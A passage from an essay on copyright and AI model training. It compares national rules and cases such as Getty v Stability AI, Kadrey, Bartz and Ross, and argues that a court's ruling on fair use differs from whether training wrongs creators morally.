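This makes national policies hard to judge by their results. A country that requires permission loses very little of the public benefit as long as other countries allow training without it, but its creators also get very little protection. For example, Getty Images dropped its main claim in London over the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025, the High Court also held that the model was not an infringing copy, and Getty obtained permission to appeal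 that ruling. Britain and Australia could avoid the problem by attaching legal obligations to sales, as Recital 106 is meant to do and as the European levy proposal would. Otherwise, their choice mainly affects developers who might have trained models there.

### Legal permission and moral permission

A court's ruling that training is fair use means that a rightsholder cannot stop it or collect damages for it under copyright, but the developer may still owe creators something morally. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost largely because of the arguments and evidence their lawyers presented, and the quality of a legal case does not change the moral claim behind it. The same training can also be lawful in Tokyo and need a licence in London, but if it wrongs an illustrator, it presumably wrongs her in both places.

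Courts also decide a narrower question than the moral one. The fourth fair-use factor concerns damage to a work's market, so a forum volunteer who never sold anything can show almost no harm, even if a company has built a profitable product partly from her answers. Judges also cannot let developers use the work freely on the condition that they support the sites it came from. If a court finds the use fair, the developer owes nothing under copyright. If it finds the use unfair, the developer faces damages and perhaps an order to stop.

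Losing in court is equally weak evidence of a moral wrong. Anthropic would have avoided most of its liability in *Bartz* by buying used copies of the books, and the authors would have received nothing from those sales. An author who objects to unpaid training has the same complaint whether the copies were pirated or bought used, and the piracy was a further, mostly separate wrong.

The cases are more useful for testing factual claims, because opposing lawyers can examine a developer's documents and question its experts. Claims in a company blog post rarely get that scrutiny. In *Ross*, that process showed that the copying had been convenient but not necessary. If a similar process showed that a leading model could not exist without unlicensed work, critics who want developers to ask permission first would have to take that seriously, however the judge ruled on the law.

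Law can also create moral duties. Once a legislature has given people a way to refuse, a developer that ignores their refusals breaks a rule that its competitors follow and that creators have relied on. In Europe, a photographer who has properly opted out has a complaint against a developer that trains on her pictures anyway, even if she has lost no sales and copyright in photographs had no deeper moral basis.
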